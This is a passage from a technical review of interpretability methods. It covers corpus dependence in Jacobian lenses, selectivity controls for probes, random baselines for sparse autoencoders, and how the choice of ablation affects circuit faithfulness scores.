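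Measuring changes in the word scores fixed this problem but left another. In early layers, the top direction made tiny changes to a huge number of tokens, most of which the model would almost never produce. After weighting each token by how likely the model was to use it, the analyst concluded that the similarity between Gemma's early layers was spurious. The analyst suspects the same of the early block in Claude but could not check. These problems affect claims about which directions matter most in a model, and a researcher could make such a claim, and get it wrong, without running a prompt. They don't affect an ordinary readout, which applies the gains before it ranks the words.

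### Fitting the lens on a different language

J also depends on the texts used to compute it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by using two lenses to read the same activations at the end of 80 prompts. They averaged Jacobians over 100 English web texts for one lens and 100 Chinese web texts for the other. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 (Chinese for "London") first.

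To find out how much two lenses would differ through sampling alone, He and colleagues fitted two per language on Ministral-3-8B, using separate sets of texts. They also compared English with German, which share a script, leaving out words that look alike in both. Another comparison used ridge translators, which are regression-based relatives of the tuned lens. The table gives results for the four layers tested in each model, from earliest to latest. (Its last column depends on a decomposition explained below.)

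| Model and lenses compared | Different top word, % of prompts | Same dominant feature, % of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese J-lens | 80, 66, 51, 62 | 26, 70, 75, 70 |
| Qwen, English and German J-lens | 80, 78, 50, 29 | 36, 63, 81, 80 |
| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge | 91, 94, 78, 24 | 11, 40, 60, 72 |
| Qwen, English J-lens and English ridge | 92, 62, 49, 49 | 9, 55, 68, 75 |
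| Ministral, English and Chinese J-lens | 100, 85, 66, 64 | 44, 78, 76, 66 |
| Ministral, two English J-lenses | 8, 1, 1, 4 | 96, 98, 98, 99 |
| Ministral, two Chinese J-lenses | 10, 6, 2, 5 | 84, 95, 99, 99 |

At layer 22 of Ministral, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top word on every prompt. A second pair of lenses, fitted on different texts, also disagreed on every prompt. Two lenses in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts at that layer, so the language of the fitting texts matters far more than the choice of texts within a language. He et al. call this dependence corpus conditionality.

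A different top word need not mean a different reading, since "London" and 伦敦 name the same city. To measure what the readings have in common, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations. It rewrites each word's row as

w = m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

where m is the average row, the d's are feature directions that all words share, the z's are the word's own coefficients (mostly zero), and r is whatever the features fail to capture. Multiplying both sides by the vector x that the lens passes to the unembedding splits the word's score in the same way. Feature i contributes zᵢ · (dᵢ · x), and the average row contributes m · x, which is the same for every word and so cannot affect the ranking.

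After the words "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature contributions add up to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects, although "bug" has only one row in the unembedding matrix for both of its senses.

The dominant feature, the one that contributes most to a lens's top score, was the same for "London" and 伦敦. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different top words, their dominant features matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. The full sets of contributions were also similar, with an average cosine of about 0.70 between the two languages' lenses across all prompts and layers. The cosine was below 0.10 for two different concepts from the same type of task, so the overlap is not just due to a few features that are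 active on everything. But two lenses fitted on the same language reached 0.98 to 0.99, so the corpus still makes a real difference.

Without the leftover term, the decomposition gets the sign of a score difference right, and its size to within half, in only 72–81% of cases. Retraining it from a different starting point can divide the same score differently among features. Because the features come from the unembedding matrix, a feature shared by two words shows that their scores have a common source in the vector x, but not how the earlier layers represented the idea.

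### Whether the model thinks in English

Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the J-lens while a model worked on a Chinese prompt. For example, when the model had to give the opposite of a word, the lens showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer. They took such results as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English.

Results from He and colleagues undermine the part of this argument that depends on the language of the words. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Both lenses read the same activations, so the same evidence would have supported both "the model thinks in English" and "the model thinks in Chinese". This disagreement was less common with lenses fitted on 300 texts, and it did not occur on control prompts whose answers were digits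 or proper nouns written the same way in both languages.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that the readout could be biased in a different way, because English words may have longer unembedding vectors, perhaps because they are more common. If the vector for "big" points the same way as the vector for its Chinese equivalent but is twice as long, "big" scores 6 when the Chinese word scores 3, and −6 when the Chinese word scores −3. English words would then be over-represented at both ends of the ranking, and researchers look only at the top. Nanda still thinks the evidence as a whole points to English as Claude's default, and expects Chinese models to use a mixture.

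The language of the fitting texts does not completely determine the language of the readout. Nanda's Qwen lens was fitted on texts from the Pile, a mostly English collection, but still produced Chinese phrases on ambiguous English sentences. Anyone who uses a ready-made lens should still know what it was fitted on. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses for eight models, six of them Qwen, used 25 prompts from a sample of the Pile for each model. A count of English and Chinese words from those lenses would partly reflect that choice.

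### Why ten prompts can be enough

These results seem at first to conflict with the finding that the number of fitting prompts hardly matters. Gurnee and colleagues varied it from 1 to 1,000 and found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses and that more brought only modest gains. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the published code suggests about 100. Small fits are popular because fitting is slow. With 100 prompts and a model with 9 billion parameters, it took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one graphics processor.

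The number of prompts and the choice of corpus affect different kinds of error. A lens fitted on n English texts differs from the lens that unlimited English text would give. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that on GPT-2 medium this sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 10 prompts to 1,000 makes it ten times smaller. The error was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same accuracy. But more English text cannot remove the difference between an English lens and a Chinese one. When He and colleagues tripled the number of texts on Qwen, which should have reduced the sampling error by about 42%, the rate of disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses barely moved, from 80, 66, 51 and 62% at the four layers to 79, 61, 54 and 64%.

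A single 128-token prompt gives the lens 8,256 Jacobians to average, one for each pair of a position and the same or a later position. These pairs are far from independent, but they cover many different words and uses. The success of a one-prompt lens therefore shows that a single text contains enough variety to be useful, and is not evidence that the Jacobian for one pair of positions would work.

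The two experiments also measure success differently. Gurnee and colleagues counted an intermediate concept as found if it appeared among the top k words at any layer, and averaged over many values of k. The other words on the list didn't affect the score, so two lenses could score equally well while agreeing on little except the target. The test used by He and colleagues was stricter because it measured whether two lenses put the same word first, though it counts "London" and its Chinese translation, 伦敦, as a disagreement.

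Two lenses that find the same target words may not be similar matrices. Ostrow and colleagues compared Jacobians from individual contexts with their average in four open models and found that the strengths of the average's channels were unlike those of any individual Jacobian. Averaging can have this effect even on very simple matrices. For example, a quarter turn clockwise and a quarter turn anticlockwise both preserve the length of every vector, but their average maps every vector to zero. A good score with few prompts therefore shows that the directions needed for the test words appear early and survive further averaging, but not that the average as a whole has converged.

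### Checks on a readout

Suppose a J-lens readout on some prompt has "fake" near the top. The easiest check is to subtract the word's average score on unrelated prompts in the same format. This removes the frequency offset and the constant part of any outlier dimension, but not the effect of the language the lens was fitted in. A lens fitted in Chinese ranks 伦敦 above "London" mainly when the activation is related to London, so this preference remains after the subtraction.

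Refitting the lens on another corpus tests how much the readout depends on the fitting texts. The first refit should use more text of the same kind, to show how much the readout changes through sampling alone. Properties of the corpus other than its language are also worth changing. He et al. suggest varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight, then reading the same activations with each lens. If "fake" appeared only with a lens fitted on texts about tests and monitoring, the word would be poor evidence that the model had recognised a test.

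Counting the distinct top words across many prompts reveals when a lens returns much the same list each time. An average rank can hide this repetition, as it did in the GPT-2 replication until the author looked at the words. The count needs a baseline, because the right answers may not vary much either. If the 60 prompts had only 12 different next words, nine distinct top words would be unremarkable. The number of different words the model itself predicts on those prompts is an easy baseline.

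The last check is to swap activations between prompts. He and colleagues kept the activation and changed the lens, and here the researcher keeps the lens and changes the activation, taking it from the matching position in a different prompt. Doing both kinds of swap separates the two influences. With the capital-city prompt and a similar one about France, the top words might look like this (the UK row is from He and colleagues and the France row is hypothetical):

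| Activation from | English lens | Chinese lens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt about the UK | London | 伦敦 |
| Prompt about France | Paris | 巴黎 |

The readout names a city that depends on the activation, in a language that depends on the lens. A researcher who saw only "London" in the top left cell could not tell whether the prompt determined the city, the language or both.

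## Do probes and learned features beat shuffled labels and random directions?

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are themselves trained, so a finding may reflect what they could fit instead of what the model represents. A probe may learn its labelled examples in a way that depends little on the model. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, and some may match a concept by chance.

### How a probe can learn the task itself

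Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs. An activation usually contains enough information to identify its word, so a flexible probe could memorise that "table" is a noun and "walk" is a verb. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe would score well even if the model had no representation of nouns and verbs.

Shuffling the labels in the ordinary way does not expose this. If every occurrence of "walk" gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises carries over to new sentences, and any probe scores near chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each distinct word one random label and kept it for every occurrence. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising words and remembering their labels. They define

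selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The study tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. The multilayer probe has one hidden layer between input and output.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
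| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear and multilayer probes did equally well on the real task, but the large multilayer probe also learned most of the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not help here.

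Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. Hewitt and Liang found some further evidence in the errors of the multilayer probe, which often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suggest that the probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" to make a distinction that ELMo itself may not make.

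### Random labels and untrained networks catch different errors

Hewitt and Liang used two controls, a control task that replaces the labels and an untrained network that removes what the model learned. Some of their findings pass one control and fail the other. Their untrained network had random context layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. The dependency task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word has a fixed answer, which is the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

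| Finding | Accuracy on ELMo (%) | Accuracy on untrained network (%) | Selectivity on ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, layer 2, linear probe | 96.6 | 96.3 | 31.4 |
| Parts of speech, layer 2, multilayer probe | 97.0 | 97.1 | 8.8 |
| Dependencies, layer 1, multilayer probe | 92.5 | 86.5 | −1.0 |

Both part-of-speech probes were more accurate on real labels than on the control task's arbitrary ones. But they did no better, or barely better, than probes on the untrained network, so their accuracy is no evidence that ELMo's context layers had learned anything about parts of speech. The dependency probe beat the untrained network by six points, so training the context layers helped. But it did slightly better on random behaviour than on real grammar, so it is unclear how much of the grammar the probe learned in its own training rather than drew from ELMo.

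Hewitt and Liang argue that the tie in part-of-speech accuracy may hide a real difference. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on layer 2. Words are easier to identify in the untrained network, so a probe there can rely more on memorised words. If a probe on layer 2 is equally accurate with less help from word identity, it must be using something else. This argument is plausible but indirect, because selectivity doesn't show what else the probe uses.

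### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task". If T is a word's part of speech and R is its representation, the information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. If the initial uncertainty is 3.6 bits, a weak probe that leaves 1 bit proves that R carries at least 2.6 bits, and a stronger one that leaves 0.2 proves at least 3.4. Restricting a probe to make it more selective can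 only loosen the bound.

They also object to the control task itself. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this argument. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors for different sentences, so in principle the vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave different vectors for different sentences. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about the model.

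To get a more useful number, they compare BERT's vectors with fixed word vectors that ignore context. The uncertainty about a word's part of speech in English is 3.61 bits. Fixed vectors reduce it to 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT reduces it to 0.23, so BERT's gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The estimated gain for parts of speech is positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations it is positive in all eleven, but never above about 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates show that even the best of 50 trained probes fell short of the ideal one.

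Which side is right depends on the claim. The strongest probe is the best test of whether an activation contains some information. But most interpretability claims are that a model represents a property in a form its later layers could easily use, and a powerful probe may perform computations that those layers do not. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction", though they do not offer a way to measure it.

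*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe. That equivalence applies only to choosing a probe, and a finding can still pass one control and fail the other, as the ELMo results show. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed to rank probes wrongly. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

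*Probing via Prompting* questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe's accuracy on random labels varied with the representation. It was 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Selectivity therefore depends on how easy it is to identify words from the representation, as well as on the capacity of the probe.

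### Probe controls in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the word-level control in much the same form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, assigns a random tag to each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy and interprets high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property. The representation may encode the property even if the model did not learn it in the layer under study, since even ELMo's untrained context layers had a selectivity of 20.6.

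In some studies, the likely shortcut is a feature other than the word, such as position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Suppose there are equal numbers of early and late activations, and 80% of the early ones and 20% of the late ones succeed. A probe that used only position would rank a random success above a random failure 80% of the time, counting ties as half.

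The paper uses two controls. The first gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks every other link between activation and label. All 50 probes at the layers in the main results beat the second control. On a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5, the Llama 3.1 8B probes won by an average of 0.284 and the Qwen 2.5 7B probes by 0.263. The probes therefore detect something other than position. It could still be something simple, such as which word the activation belongs to, because the shuffle breaks that link too.

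### Replacing parts of an SAE with random vectors

Researchers train SAEs without labels, so there are none to shuffle. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model underneath, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector helps determine when the feature is active, and its decoder vector is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The paper trains three restricted versions:

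- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder vector starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

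An observation from ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen version. An SAE that was 5% of the way through one training run already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting points.

The researchers drew uniform random vectors and covariance-matched ones, which should be harder to beat. The main tests covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 features per SAE for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The tests used two common SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which select active features differently.

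Two of the paper's four measures are explained variance and an explanation score for how well a feature's description predicts which passages activate it. Sparse probing uses the SAE's one or five most informative features to identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing transfers feature values between inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds:

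| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
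| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

No single random baseline came close to trained SAEs on everything, although the paper's summary is that random baselines match them. On probing, a baseline with a frozen decoder scored 0.69, against 0.72 for trained SAEs. The 0.73 on editing, also against 0.72, came from a different baseline with a soft-frozen decoder.

The baselines also differ in which measures they can test. Probing and explanation scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen-decoder version has a trained encoder. Its good probing score therefore shows that the test is insensitive to decoder directions, but doesn't show that random features pass it. The frozen-encoder version is a better comparison for these measures, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its features had explanation scores above 0.7, whereas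 the trained SAE averaged 0.90. On one-feature probing, where guessing gives 0.5, the frozen-encoder version achieved 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for random activation patterns, but with 73,728 of them to choose from, some will track almost any concept.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because each vector only has to keep a minimum cosine, such as 0.8, to its starting point. A vector at 0.8 can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. According to the paper's calculation, the decoder's vectors have almost no chance of aligning closely with a given true feature, but they can still move a long way towards one. As the minimum cosine rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from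 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. With the decoder completely frozen, it was 0.562. The paper describes the first three scores as largely stable, but the four scores together suggest that editing depends on the part of each direction that the SAE is free to learn.

The versions score similarly on causal editing at the other two layers. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing could score about 0.5, so similar scores at these layers are weak evidence about either version. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

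### What a significant but small gap supports

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests whether the trained SAEs did better than each baseline by more than the variation between seeds. Across three layers, two SAE designs and five baselines, there are 30 comparisons per measure. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The results differ sharply between baselines:

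| Baseline | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Frozen encoder | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

If training gave no advantage, about 1.5 of 30 comparisons would be significant at p < 0.05 by chance. The observed counts of 20 and 21 are far above that, although the comparisons are not independent because they share the same trained SAEs. Trained SAEs therefore do beat random ones in most of these comparisons. The 30 out of 30 on explained variance is less informative, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations and a frozen SAE has fewer ways to do so.

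A significant gap can still be too small to support the usual interpretation of a score. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on editing, while a frozen decoder with random directions scored 0.492. This is evidence of a difference, but the 0.512 alone can't support the claim that the SAE found the model's own features, because random directions score nearly as high.

A non-significant gap does not show that two scores are equal. With three seeds, the test could not distinguish 0.721 from 0.692 on probing at layer 12, because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026. More seeds might have made the difference significant.

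### The case for trained SAEs

The paper describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Its experiments with artificial data support that distinction. The researchers built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a simple design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. SAEs can therefore find true features under favourable conditions, but the reconstruction score does not show whether they have. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

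Noise in the tests may hide some of the benefit of training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same evaluation repeatedly on one unchanged SAE. On one-feature probing, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.035 before noise became an unlikely explanation, more than the gap between 0.721 and 0.692. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, lowered that threshold to 0.004. Nobody seems to have run the frozen baselines on the newer version yet. Doing so would show much more clearly how far they are from trained SAEs.

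Chanin also used artificial data with known features to test whether probing scores track SAE quality. The rank correlation between one-feature probing accuracy and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones was 0.70. For features that the SAEs were too small to cover, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. Probing is therefore a meaningful test, but it can miss differences in quality. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

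In the SAEBench comparison of trained and untrained models, the untrained model did better at removing one category while leaving others intact. This is weak evidence against trained features, because Chanin found that scores on this kind of test got worse as SAEs trained, at all but the smallest settings.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a more direct defence. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found SAE features worse than simple methods at making a model write about a chosen topic. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features' labels were to blame. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. A feature matched "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They also filtered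 out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the selected features. On several of the sites, this worked about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so a label based only on when a feature was active could predict what the feature would make the model write. That is stronger evidence for the label than a convincing description. But the comparison was with prompting, LoRA and other trained features, and a soft-frozen SAE put through the same selection might also do well. Until someone tests this, the result is better evidence that well-chosen features are useful than that their directions need to be learned.

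### Which property of a random control matters

Random weights differ from trained ones in many ways, so a gap between them does not show what training changed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, address this by giving random weights one trained property at a time. For each convolutional layer of an image classifier, they measure how well a linear decoder reconstructs a patch of the layer's input from that layer's output. The score is R², the share of the variance that the decoder recovers.

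In 10 of 13 networks, trained layers preserved less of their input on average than random layers did. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on small images. The researchers then copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones:

| Property copied from the trained layer | Effect on recovery of the input |
|---|---|
| Singular vectors (the directions the layer reads and writes) | Higher in 11 of 13 networks |
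| Singular values (how strongly it amplifies each direction) | Lower in all 13 |
| Activation sparsity (how often each output is active) | Lower in all 13 |
| Scale and shift of the normalisation step | Lower in 9 of the 10 that have one |

These effects can cancel. In ResNet50, the trained and random layers differed by only −0.003 on average, but copying the singular vectors raised recovery by 0.035, while copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021 and copying the sparsity lowered it by 0.022. A trained network can therefore tie with a random baseline even when the two work differently.

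Spiridonov and colleagues count a property as explaining a network's gap if copying it removes at least half of the squared difference, summed over layers. By this rule, sparsity explains the gap in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the normalisation settings explain it in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and the singular vectors explain it in MobileNetV2. No single property explains it in the other four networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. The researchers tried up to eight candidates per network, including some combinations, and treat a match as an association, not proof of a cause.

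They also ran a version of the shuffled-label control. Larger decoders scored above 0.1 on shuffled targets in 42% of cases, exceeding the 10% limit set in advance. But the comparison between trained and random layers was more reliable than the scores, since the sign of the difference stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when they switched from the linear decoder to the largest one.

The SAE baselines allow a similar comparison, because uniform and covariance-matched vectors differ in only one property. At layer 12 of Gemma, matching the covariance raised the frozen BatchTopK decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, a third of the way to the trained SAE's 0.852. This gain requires only the overall shape of the activations, without any individual features. For the frozen encoder, the same change lowered explained variance from 0.475 to 0.112, so covariance-matched vectors are not always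 the harder baseline to beat.

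## What survives when prompt-dependent activity is replaced by an average

Ablation changes the trained model itself by replacing an activation with a value that does not depend on the prompt. If the model still does a task well, the task did not need the prompt-dependent part of that activation. But different replacement values can give very different results.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

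Suppose one component of a model outputs a single number, which is 12 on half of the prompts and 8 on the rest. A later layer subtracts 10 and answers "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if it is negative. The three most common ablations replace the component's output as follows:

- Zero ablation uses 0 on every prompt.
- Mean ablation uses the average over a reference set of prompts, here 10.
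- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, picked at random.

The error below is the squared difference from the original result, averaged over prompts.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Result on "yes" prompts | Result on "no" prompts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 or 8 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 | 104 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Resample | 12 or 8 at random | +2 or −2 | +2 or −2 | 8 |

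The component's output has a constant part, 10, and a varying part, which is +2 or −2 depending on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, so the mean squared error is 2² = 4. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, which adds 10² = 100 to the error. Resample ablation replaces the varying part with that of another prompt, which doubles the error of mean ablation to 8.

Zero ablation would make the component appear 26 times as important as mean ablation would. Nearly all of the importance that zero ablation measures comes from a constant that the later layer depends on and that carries no information about the prompt.

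### The reference set in the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known use of mean ablation, studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across such prompts, the model assigns a higher logit to the indirect object than to the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

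Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they ablated all the other heads and checked whether the model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later layers may depend on a head's average output, and zeroing heads gave noisy results.

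"Interpretability in the Wild" computes the averages for mean ablation over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", rather than over the test sentences. Every test sentence repeats a name, so their average would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. The paper also averages separately for each of its 15 sentence templates, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

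| Reference set | What the average keeps | What mean ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences, one template at a time | Grammar, that a name comes next, that a name is repeated | Which names |
| Three-name sentences, one template at a time | Grammar, that a name comes next | Which names, and that one is repeated |
| Three-name sentences, all templates together | That a name comes next | Also the grammar of each position |
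| General web text | Whatever most text has in common | Almost everything about the task |

Wang and colleagues used the second of these sets, and the circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. These heads therefore account for most of the choice between the names once the rest of the model has supplied the grammar and made a name likely to come next. The result does not show that the heads could complete the sentence without the rest of the model.

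Performance can also survive an ablation because other components take over. When the researchers ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had mostly not been copying the name began to do so. A small loss therefore shows that the model can perform the task without a component's varying output, but the model may still rely on that output when it is available.

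### How the score changes with the method

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it keeps, such as the 87% above. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured this circuit's faithfulness with small changes in method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. A score over 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

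Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts in the reference set. The toy example suggests why. An average over n random prompts differs a little from the true average, and the expected error of mean ablation becomes

4 × (1 + 1/n)

With n = 1, this is resample ablation, and the error is 8. The error falls to about 4.6 with n = 7, roughly the number of sentences per template in the original study, and to 4.04 with n = 100. Real models are not linear, but the formula predicts both trends that Miller and colleagues observed.

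Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the right answer. One connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it unchanged. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resample ablation but compared the results with a zero-ablation answer, so their search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a circuit is correct only relative to a type of ablation, because the ablation helps to define the task.

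Whether a circuit appears prompt-specific can depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit works better on the band of inputs it was extracted from. The advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the small advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence, because zero ablation made the circuits in the larger models fail almost completely, leaving little performance to compare. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain performance.

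### Causal scrubbing and optimal ablation

According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, researchers usually want to test the claim that a component's output contains no information relevant to the task, and rarely the claim that the model doesn't use the component. The argument for resampling is that it breaks the output's link to the prompt while preserving its usual range of values, which may still matter to the model's behavior.

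For example, suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the later layer uses only the square, which is always 1. Resample ablation correctly has no effect, because the sign is irrelevant. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the component never outputs, and changes the result from 1 to 0. So resampling has a larger effect than mean ablation in the earlier example and a smaller effect in this one.

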